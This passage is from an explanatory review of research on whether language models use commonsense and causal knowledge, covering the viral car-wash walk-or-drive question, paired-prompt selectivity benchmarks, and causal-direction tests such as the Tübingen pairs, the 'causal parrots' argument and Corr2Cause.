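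The models' explanations help show what had changed. GPT-3.5 rejected the swimming cap because "it is designed to keep water out rather than hold it in". It identified the relevant property but did not infer that an upside-down cap would hold water for the same reason. GPT-4o made that inference and chose the cap every time. For sweeping a floor without a broom, GPT-4o always chose a wig, explaining that the hair could work like bristles, whereas GPT-3.5 never chose it. For taking a hot cake out of the oven, Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always chose a saucepan lid, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose a beach towel and usually suggested folding it for extra protection. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but they fit the choices well.

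The improvement probably doesn't come from memorised answers, since the problems were new and the wrong objects were the ones that text associates with the tool. Gjerde and colleagues concede that the general pattern is familiar, because the web contains plenty of advice on improvising with household objects. But applying that pattern to a wig still takes more than recalling a use someone has written down.

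Both GPT models did badly on one problem. Asked what to use to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, they usually chose a peeler, while 80% of people chose a ruler. The researchers suggest that knowing a thin, hard edge will go through a cucumber even if it isn't sharp may require experience of handling rulers and soft food. That is plausible, and Glenberg and Robertson thought text would lack this kind of knowledge. But this is one problem out of 20, and the peeler was a reasonable mistake because it was the only object with a blade.

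The best models in this comparison came out in 2024, before reasoning models were common. Models in 2026 normally work through a problem before answering, which helped GPT-4o, so they would probably match or beat people on the same 20 problems. Since those problems are now public, new ones would make a fairer test.

Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, still holds that children have abilities that AI lacks. The tool task no longer gives that claim much support if it only involves choosing an object from a list. It is still relevant to physical skill, because choosing the wig does not show that a model could control a robot well enough to sweep with one. The problems also state the goal and identify the missing tool, whereas a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash has to work out what the trip requires.

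## The car wash question: acting on an unstated requirement

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. But the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, so the right answer is to drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes how the question spread to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments.

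Every chatbot can say what a car wash is for. The question is difficult because it leaves out the requirement that the car be at the car wash, while the short distance suggests walking.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

Within days, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and reported the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

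| Correct answers out of ten | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4) |
| 8 | 2 (GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning) |
| 7 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 (including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Some of the first correct answers were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar first gave the correct answer, to drive, on the grounds that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the ten later runs, its output repeated this argument but ended each time with advice to walk. Claude Opus 4.5's answer was to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it.

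A perfect score isn't conclusive either. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, while the newer and larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times out of ten. The small model may have inferred that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may just tend to recommend driving.

Wunderlich also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question. 71.5% chose "drive" and 28.5% chose "walk", so GPT-5 did about as well as people did. Some of them may have clicked without reading. But if everyone who read the question got it right and everyone else chose at random, then 57% of the sample must have answered without reading it. Some people probably read the question and still got it wrong.

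Others blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a complaint that it was a "stupid and unclear example". A reader might think it is about whether such a short trip is worth driving, or assume that the car is already at the car wash. However, the question offers driving as an option, which implies that the car is with the person asking. The models' reasons were mostly about saving fuel and helping the environment, which also doesn't suggest a misunderstanding about where the car was.

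### The same curve with and without the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that the answer "drive" doesn't show whether a model has considered that the car must be at the car wash. Testing this also requires a question where the car isn't needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that recommends driving in that case too may have answered the original question without considering the requirement.

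They began with seven models whose weights anyone can download. For each question they calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to get coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The table gives four of the seven models.

| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for the car wash at 10 m | First drives for coffee at | First drives to the car wash at |
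|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

If the requirement settled the matter, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance. In six of the models it started out positive and fell as the distance grew, just as it did for coffee. The car wash curve was roughly the coffee curve moved down by a constant:

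s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

where d is the distance and δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. The requirement did affect the answer, but usually not enough. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B still favoured walking to the car wash by odds of about 130 to 1 (e^4.9).

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, at odds of about 2.5 to 1, so a small shift towards driving was enough to reverse it. In Wunderlich's test, where the model wrote out a reason, it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs.

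Li and colleagues emphasise the similar shapes of the two curves, which have correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. But any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate, and it is reasonable to be more confident about driving 50 kilometres than 50 metres, even when both trips require the car. It matters more whether the requirement outweighs the distance. In a similar test about prices, where the cheaper place couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price. The method also made the models answer immediately, so it doesn't show what they would do after working through the problem.

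### Five kinds of requirement

Li and colleagues wrote a 500-prompt test to see how common such mistakes are, and ran each prompt ten times on 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option.

| What the model has to notice | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The chosen means can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
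| A precondition doesn't hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |
| The place doesn't offer the service | Tyre repairs at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| A step or a time limit gets in the way | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

Presence requirements, such as needing the car at the car wash, were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Scores on them ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They may be harder because a prompt about a sofa or a flat tyre has to mention the thing that causes the problem, whereas nothing in the car wash question draws attention to where the car is.

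The models also did better when the misleading cue was weaker. On 19 scenarios, each written with three strengths of cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 84.3% with the weak one. But the car wash versions of these prompts don't mention wanting to wash the car. They only ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash that is 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Most people would drive two miles anyway, so a correct answer to the two-mile version is little evidence that the model noticed the requirement.

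Average accuracy was only 73.9% on the test's rewritten prompts, in which the requirement no longer applied. This suggests that some models chose the cautious option whether or not they had a reason to. However, the rewrites often changed much more than the requirement, and the original and rewritten prompts differed in length by about ten words on average.

### Scoring both halves of a pair

Li and colleagues therefore built a set of 100 minimal pairs called CORE-100. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. Five people rated each version. A pair stayed in only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version and the two answers were opposite. Two more people checked that only the intended fact had changed.

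The car wash question's number from the 500-prompt test is on the list of rejected scenarios, so the original question apparently didn't make the final 100. A scenario could be rejected because of any of its versions, including one with an awkward extra clause, so the rejection doesn't prove that people find the original ambiguous.

Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same action when the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

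S = p_A − p_R

A model that always adapts correctly has a selectivity of S = 1. A model that always recommends driving has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so S = 0, even though it gets every ordinary car wash question right.

Ordinary tests report only p_A. Averaging the accuracy on both halves of the pairs gives a fairer score:

B = ½ × (p_A + (1 − p_R))

There are two ways to go wrong. Over-activation, OA = p_R, is acting on a requirement that isn't there, and under-activation, UA = 1 − p_A, is missing one that is. Subtracting B from p_A shows how much the ordinary score flatters a model:

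p_A − B = ½ × (p_A − 1 + p_R) = ½ × (OA − UA)

Claude Opus 4.6 has p_A = 1.00 and p_R = 0.18, so its OA is 0.18 and its UA is 0. Its ordinary score is 100%, but its average over both halves is 91%, so the ordinary score is too high by ½ × 0.18 = 0.09. Its selectivity is 0.82.

Li and colleagues ran ten models in July 2026, seven times on each version. The ordinary score flattered all ten.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
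|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and its lead of 0.009 is far too small to be meaningful. The comparison favours people, because the same ratings were used to select the pairs. A pair was kept only if at least four of the five raters agreed on every version, so their p_A had to be at least 0.8 and their p_R at most 0.2, which made their selectivity at least 0.6. New raters who had not helped select the pairs would probably score somewhat lower than 0.867.

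Selectivity counts both mistakes equally, although one can matter much more in practice. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, whereas walking to have a car washed means the car can't be washed. A person who only wanted useful advice might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. But we need both the gift card and car wash questions to find out whether a model's answer depends on the requirement.

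Presence requirements were again the hardest. The ten models together respected them 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for each of the other kinds. When asked how to get across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 respected presence requirements 47% of the time, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that leading models have not solved the car wash problem. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the 16 scenarios of this kind.

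Models can make the same mistake when grading answers as when giving them. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of the answers, with instructions that described the original requirement. Some of the questions had the requirement removed, and GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. Without the description, it graded every answer correctly.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

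A model that recommends walking may not know that the car has to be at the car wash, or it may know this but fail to use it, possibly because the short distance suggests walking. The difference matters for Marcus's argument. If the knowledge is missing, models need another way to acquire it, perhaps including the kind of explicit world model he recommends. If they have it but don't use it, different instructions or more time to reason might be enough.

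Jo's experiments suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the relevant knowledge. Jo changed the distance to 100 metres and asked the model the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with facts about the user, including that her car is in the driveway | 30% |
| Adviser, with four reasoning steps | 85% |
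| Adviser, with the steps and the facts | 95% |
| Adviser, with the steps, the facts and further background | 100% |

The four steps, which come from job interview advice, are to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result. They contain no information about cars, so Claude must already have had the knowledge it needed. The steps helped much more than telling Claude where the car was. With the steps alone, Claude described the task as being about the car in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones.

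A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same short instructions, and the model recommended driving in all 100 runs. When Jo put the four steps into the much longer instructions of an interview-coaching program, the success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

Jo argues that the longer instructions encouraged Claude to state its answer before reasoning. One response began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the steps, including that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. A language model writes from left to right, so later reasoning can't change an answer it has already written. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by moving the steps or removing the instructions about answering first. The longer prompt also told Claude to play a job candidate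 and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, either of which could have contributed.

Jo asked only the version in which driving is correct, so instructions that made Claude recommend driving everywhere would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing three kinds of reasoning instruction on four models, using both halves of each pair. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.041. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it act on absent requirements slightly more often and didn't help it notice real ones.

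This doesn't refute Jo's result, because three of the four models already respected more than 90% of the requirements that applied and had little room to improve, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had started from zero on the car wash question. The same instructions had seemed to help on the 500-prompt test, where the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout got right on all ten runs rose from 51% to 58%. But that share fell from 67% to 57% on the prompts with a hidden requirement, so the whole gain came from the prompts without one.

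*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that models fail to use knowledge they have. In each of its 1,145 prompts, a user asks for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that invite a calculation. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and rejected the plan 54.8% of the time. Models did worse when prompts contained more irrelevant numbers, which supports the idea that prominent details distract them from the unstated requirement.

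The researchers then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but helped anyway, and asked those models about the underlying fact without the task. The models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task had suppressed knowledge the models already had.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The follow-up questions covered only cases in which a model had mentioned the problem in its first answer, and so had already shown that it knew the relevant fact. The cases in which a model never mentioned the problem are more important, because the model might have lacked the knowledge. These made up between 29% and 60% of answers for each of the 12 models. The researchers also kept prompts on which a strong model had failed, so the scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

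Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check whether the task was feasible raised scores substantially. But every task in their set was impossible, so a model that judged more tasks impossible, regardless of whether they were, would also have improved. Pairing each prompt with a similar but possible task, such as carrying water in an ordinary spoon, would show whether the instruction made the models more accurate or only more cautious.

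### How newer models answer

How much a model reasons before answering seems to matter. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said that the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off. But in *The Carwash Test*, the blogger chorrocks used ChatGPT 5.4 in extended thinking mode and still got the answer "walk" for a car wash 100 feet away. Li and colleagues used each company's default settings and didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so a model such as GPT-5.4 might do better on their pairs with more reasoning.

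Opper also runs a website where several models answer and debate the same question. In one discussion recorded by June 2026, Grok, Claude Sonnet and Kimi argued for walking. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, recorded by July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all chose driving and explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

By then the question was famous, so contamination may explain those answers. Claude Fable 5 called it "a classic trick question". In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, cited reports of the viral test while answering it. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said people could no longer trick models with the example because "it's been learned".

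Models can still make the mistake again when the setting changes. When a user put the car wash question inside unfinished computer code, Opper recorded 15 of 26 models choosing "walk", though some of the models were old. The question about new tyres is a better test than the original because it has the same hidden requirement and is much less well known.

Nobody seems to have published a repeated test of the car wash question on the newest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. These models would almost certainly recommend driving. SimpleBench provides some broader evidence, with more than 200 questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The site has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model tested. But SimpleBench reports ordinary accuracy,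 so it can't show whether a model would also recognise when there is no trick.

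## Recalling which of two things causes the other

The car wash question tests whether a model uses information it has probably learned. Much of the research on causal knowledge uses a simpler test, in which a model must identify which of two things, such as altitude and temperature, affects the other. Language models do this very well, and the dispute is over whether they do more than repeat what people have written.

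### Finding the direction in the numbers

The best-known test began as a problem in statistics. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) collected 100 pairs of variables, known as the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, from fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. One pair lists the altitude and average temperature of a set of weather stations. A program gets the two columns of numbers without their names and has to decide which variable causes the other. The answer is altitude, because moving a station up a mountain makes it colder, but warming a station doesn't move it downhill.

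Correlation is no help, since it is the same in both directions. Statistical methods therefore need an extra assumption. A common one is that the effect equals some function of the cause plus random noise that doesn't depend on the cause:

y = f(x) + e, with e independent of x

For example, suppose stations are equally often at height 1, 2 or 3, in arbitrary units, and the temperature is 10 minus the height, plus 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss. Each height allows two neighbouring temperatures. But the number of heights each temperature allows varies, since 10 can only mean height 1 and 7 can only mean height 3, while 9 could mean height 1 or 2 and 8 could mean height 2 or 3. The noise is independent of the supposed cause only if that cause is height, so height is probably the cause.

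A program can fit a curve in each direction and choose the direction whose leftover errors look more independent of the input, as *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) did for 86 real pairs. The method can't work if the relationship is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow a bell curve, because both directions then fit equally well. Mooij and colleagues also assumed that the two variables had no common cause and did not both affect each other. Even with these assumptions, the method got only 63% of the pairs right, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. Later methods did better, and *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) reports 82%.

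### Names instead of numbers

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models only the names of the variables, not the numbers. *LMPriors* (2022) had already tried something similar, with names and short descriptions, and narrowly beat the best method that used numbers. Kıcıman's team did much better, according to the scores reprinted in *CausalEval* (2024).

| Method | Information used | Accuracy |
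|---|---|---|
| Additive noise, 2014 | Numbers | 63% |
| Best numbers-only result known in 2022 | Numbers | 83.3% |
| Language model, 2022 | Names and descriptions | 83.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Names | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, told that it is a helpful assistant for causal reasoning | Names | 86% |
| GPT-3.5, asked for the direction with step-by-step reasoning | Names | 89% |
| GPT-4, asked in the same way | Names | 96% |

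(The studies used slightly different selections of pairs, and some gave less weight to pairs that resembled each other.)

These methods do different tasks, because a language model needs the names of the variables and a statistical program doesn't. Mooij and colleagues had also decided the correct directions themselves, from what they knew about the variables. GPT-4 therefore had the kind of information they had used, and its 96% score means that it nearly always agreed with them. This ability is useful to scientists, who normally know what their variables are, but it isn't a better way of finding causes in data.

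Kıcıman's team also tested whether GPT-4 had memorised the collection. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) report in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* that GPT-4, given part of a data table from the collection, could fill in 61% of the rest. This is strong evidence of contamination, though it doesn't show that GPT-4 used what it had memorised to choose the directions. It may not have needed to, because even a model that had never seen the Tübingen pairs would have read many times that it gets colder higher up. Remembering that fact is part of knowing about altitude, so it doesn't make the scores misleading in the way that memorising the test would.

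### Correlations between sentences

Zečević, Willig and colleagues tried to explain in *Causal Parrots* (2023) how a system trained only on text could answer causal questions at all. Like Pearl, they pointed out that the text already contains other people's conclusions about causes.

Zečević and colleagues expressed this idea with structural causal models. The variables in these models are usually things like altitude, but they can also be statements about causes. The researchers call one model "meta" with respect to another if observing the variables of the first is enough to answer questions about interventions in the second.

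Countries where people eat more chocolate have won more Nobel prizes per person, with a correlation of 0.79. The likely reason is that rich countries can afford both chocolate and research. In a simplified version of this example, half of all countries are rich. A rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, separately, a 50% chance of winning many prizes. Poor countries never eat a lot of chocolate or win many prizes.

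- P(many prizes) = ½ × ½ = ¼
- P(many prizes | much chocolate) = ½, because only rich countries eat a lot of chocolate
- P(many prizes | do(much chocolate)) = ¼, because giving people chocolate doesn't make their country rich

Someone with only the country figures would see that countries where people eat a lot of chocolate are three times as likely to win many prizes as other countries (½ against ⅙), and might conclude that chocolate helps. The meta model has a single variable, whose value is a diagram with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes. The diagram shows that chocolate has no effect on prizes, so the answer must be the overall rate of ¼.

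Ordinary sentences can serve the same purpose as the diagram. Suppose a model's training text contains 100 passages in which someone asks whether a country would win more prizes if its people ate more chocolate. In 95 of them the reply is no, and in the other five someone jokes that it would. A model that learns only which replies follow which questions will answer "no" with a probability of 0.95. The correlation it has learned between sentences gives the right answer about an intervention, even though the correlation between chocolate and prizes is misleading.

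### What the parrot argument has shown

The definition is sound, and the chocolate example proves that meta models exist. The claim about language models is a conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Zečević and colleagues judged it infeasible, or nearly so, to trace correct answers back to the training text, and they tested only whether models gave known causal facts as answers.

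Zečević and colleagues tested the models on 36 questions about everyday physics. GPT-3 scored 61%, two other models scored below 20%, and GPT-4, which they added later, scored 92%. GPT-3's answers about causes also changed with the wording of the question. These results show that the older models were unreliable, but not that their correct answers were recitations. Zečević and colleagues acknowledged that they could not give a definitive answer. A year later, *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless presented the claim that language models are causal parrots as a finding of recent research.

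One test in *Causal Parrots* counts against the conjecture. It used invented words such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg" in short chains, where one thing causes a second and the second causes a third. GPT-4 got all six questions right, although its training text could not have included what a Quab causes. Even if GPT-4 was reciting the general rule that causes form chains, it applied that rule to new words, which goes beyond repeating text and is what Marcus means by symbol manipulation.

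Zečević and colleagues also criticised the Tübingen pairs because some of the official answers are educated guesses. Their example of a doubtful pair was the week in which a cow's milk was sampled and the protein content of the milk. That is a poor example, because the protein in milk can't change the date. But it does show that a model could get some pairs right by using the rule that time is never an effect, without any information about milk.

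Feng and colleagues found better evidence for the parrot view in OLMo, a small model whose training text is public. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears in that text 13,652 times and the reverse claim 99 times. OLMo was more accurate about causal relations that its training text stated more often.

Frequently stated facts might simply be easier, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They made up 100 causal relations between invented things, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each statement into documents up to 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on them. Accuracy rose with the number of repetitions, and OLMo became less confident when the researchers added reversed statements. The researchers set the frequencies themselves, which makes this an intervention in Pearl's sense. It shows that repetition improves recall in a small model. It can't show that models can do nothing but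 recall, because people too could learn what a blaonge causes only by being told.

### Learning causes from other people

Zečević and colleagues argue that understanding means learning from physical measurements, and that reading an article about the result lacks this. By that standard, hardly anyone understands that smoking causes cancer, because most of us learned it from teachers, doctors and warnings on packets. They accept that people usually recall that it is colder at higher altitudes rather than consult weather records. They also count a model as causal with respect to a question if it can supply the right fact about an intervention, wherever the fact came from. That definition is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that language models "cannot be causal".

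A reliable report can supply causal knowledge. The more important question is what the listener can then do with the report. Someone who has learned that temperature falls with altitude, and understands it, will realise that a heated hut on a mountain can be warm. Someone who has only memorised the sentence may not. A good test would therefore take a familiar causal claim and add circumstances in which it no longer holds. (People can also check a claim by trying it out, and whether a model can learn to do that by reading about experiments is a separate question.)

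Feng and colleagues tested whether language models consider context when judging causal claims. For example, rain may cause flooding during a downpour in a city with poor drains, but not when the rain is light and the drains are good. They took 100 everyday causal claims and added contexts that supported or undermined them. GPT-4o agreed with 87% of the claims without context, 96% with supporting contexts and 35% with undermining ones. A model that only repeated the familiar claim would have agreed equally often in all three conditions.

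The test has weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote the contexts itself, although 13 people evaluated them, and phrases like "good drains" may make the expected answer obvious. GPT-4o was clearly using the context, but not reliably. On a second set of claims, it still agreed with a claim 60% of the time when the context undermined it.

### Questions about recent news

Tests such as Corr2Cause and CLadder rule out memorised answers by putting all the necessary information in the question. Another way is to ask about events that happened after a model's training ended. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with a test called CausalProbe-2024, based on BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024. GPT-3.5 turned the articles into questions about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. The harder version included false causes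 designed to mislead. The paper compared CausalProbe-2024 with three earlier tests.

| Test | Source material | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easier | News from 2024 | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
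| CausalProbe, harder | News from 2024 | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues concluded that the models mainly retrieve causal knowledge and can't work out new causal relations. The drop is large, but the tests differ in more than the age of their material. CausalNet is newer than e-CARE, yet three of the four models did better on it. GPT-3.5 also wrote the CausalProbe answer key, so any mistakes in the key would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

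The check that the news questions were unfamiliar is also doubtful. It relies on models assigning very low probabilities to some words in unseen text. But Llama 2 and Llama 3 assigned higher probabilities to the least likely words in the news questions than to those in COPA, which would suggest that the news was more familiar. The publication dates are better evidence, since all four models' training data ended by August 2023, but a new article may still describe a familiar kind of event, such as a flood closing a road.

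Comparing old and new texts of the same kind would be more informative. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) did this with sentences from medical abstracts. Some came from a collection used to train six of the seven models tested, and the rest were published after training had ended. The models had to classify each sentence as claiming a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. For the six models, accuracy on the old and new sentences differed by less than 1.5 points.

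The researchers took this as evidence that the models lacked a structured representation of causes, not that they had seen too few examples. But the six models scored between 17% and 25%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. If a model can't do a task at all, familiar sentences can't help it much. The task also tested whether models could classify claims, not whether they knew which were true.

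### Graphs drawn after the training ended

Amit Sharma, who had worked with Kıcıman on the 2023 study, later helped to show that many of the standard tests were unsafe. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, looked at the task of drawing a whole causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The usual score is

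F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's arrows that are correct and R is the share of the correct arrows that it found.

They first gave models such as GPT-4 only the name of a well-known graph and asked for its variables. The F1 score for the variables was 0.75 on a small graph called Asia and 1.00 on one called Cancer, but only 0.06 on a larger one about insurance. They then repeated the test on four graphs that experts had published more recently, and the score was 0 every time.

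A method using only a language model reached an F1 score of 0.93 for the arrows in the Asia graph, but it scored much lower on the new graphs. The table compares its scores with those of the best of seven statistical methods and the better of two methods that combined a language model with data.

| New graph | Language model only | Data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
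| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Complications of COVID-19 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Memorisation probably explains part of the gap between old and new graphs, but the new ones may also be harder. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed a good deal, and an arrow needed support from only two of them. GPT-4 Turbo, whose training ended after the new graphs had appeared, did about as well as earlier models. The scores of 0.56 and 0.60 show that the models had learned something about these subjects without memorising the graphs. Combining what they had learned with data worked best, which suggests that each supplied information the other lacked.

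A memorised graph doesn't always help, either. In a textbook example called Earthquake, two neighbours, John and Mary, phone when a burglar alarm goes off. Given the graph's name and its variables, models in Srivastava's study supplied every arrow correctly. But when Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one pair of variables at a time, it replied that it had no information about John or Mary. A model's recall depends on the prompt, so failing to recite a graph is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

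More recent work somewhat supports the view that models use the variables' meanings. *DMCD* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to draft a graph from descriptions of the variables, then checks the graph with statistical tests. The researchers looked for signs that the model had memorised the graphs and found none. When they changed how the variables were presented, to make a memorised graph less useful, the system still scored 0.79 on one dataset about ecosystems and up to 0.88 on others about computer systems. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the language model would have done without the data.

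Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how the leading models of late 2026 do on old and new causal questions. They would almost certainly get nearly all the Tübingen pairs right, but the pairs have been on the web for so many years that high scores would no longer show much. *Caliper* (2026) examines whether models rely on particular words or on causal structure, but it too uses public tests, including e-CARE. A better test would use causal findings published after a model's training ended, with two questions about each finding, one set in circumstances where the effect occurs and one where something prevents it.

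## Working out causes from given statistics

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a test named Corr2Cause. A model reads which variables correlate and which are independent, then decides whether a causal claim follows. The variables are just A, B and C, so remembered facts about altitude or smoking don't help.

### When correlations settle a direction

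Suppose that A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A and C are independent. Does A directly cause B?

There must be a link between A and B and another between B and C, but none between A and C. The arrows on the two links can point in four ways.

| Graph | A and C | A and C, once we know B |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | Correlate | Independent |
| A ← B ← C | Correlate | Independent |
| A ← B → C | Correlate | Independent |
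| A → B ← C | Independent | Correlate |

A and C are independent only in the last graph, so B must be their common effect, and A does cause B. For example, rain and a sprinkler on a timer both wet the grass, but knowing that it rained doesn't help you work out whether the sprinkler has run.

Suppose one statement changes, so that A and C correlate but are independent given B, meaning that once we know B, also knowing A doesn't help us predict C. The other three graphs all fit. Corr2Cause counts a claim as valid only if it is true in every graph that fits. A causes B in one of these graphs and B causes A in the other two, so the claim no longer follows. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because all three graphs predict the same pattern of correlations.

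The reasoning depends on two assumptions. The first is that there are no hidden variables. If one hidden variable affected both A and B, and another affected both B and C, A and C would still be independent, but A would not cause B. The second assumption, called faithfulness, rules out accidental independence. If A raised C directly and lowered it by exactly the same amount through B, A and C would be independent even though A causes C, and B would be a cause of C rather than an effect.

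To build the test, Jin and colleagues generated every distinct graph with two to six variables, 6,325 in all, and sorted them into 2,376 groups whose members fit the same correlations. They then wrote claims about each pair of variables, for example that one causes the other directly or indirectly, or that the two have a common cause. The right answer is "yes" for 18.6% of the resulting 207,972 questions.

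### Why the trained models collapsed

Always answering "no" gets 85% of the test questions right, so Jin and colleagues used the F1 score for "yes" answers instead of accuracy. Random guessing scored 0.20 and GPT-4 scored 0.29. The best of the 17 models, a version of BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.33. Comparing these scores with random guessing makes the models look better than they are, because always answering "yes", as one version of GPT-3 did, scores 0.26.

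Further training on Corr2Cause questions seemed to solve the problem. Jin and colleagues then changed the test questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answers, either rewording the claims or reversing the alphabet so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

| Model, after training on Corr2Cause | Original questions | Reworded claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
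| GPT-2 Large | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

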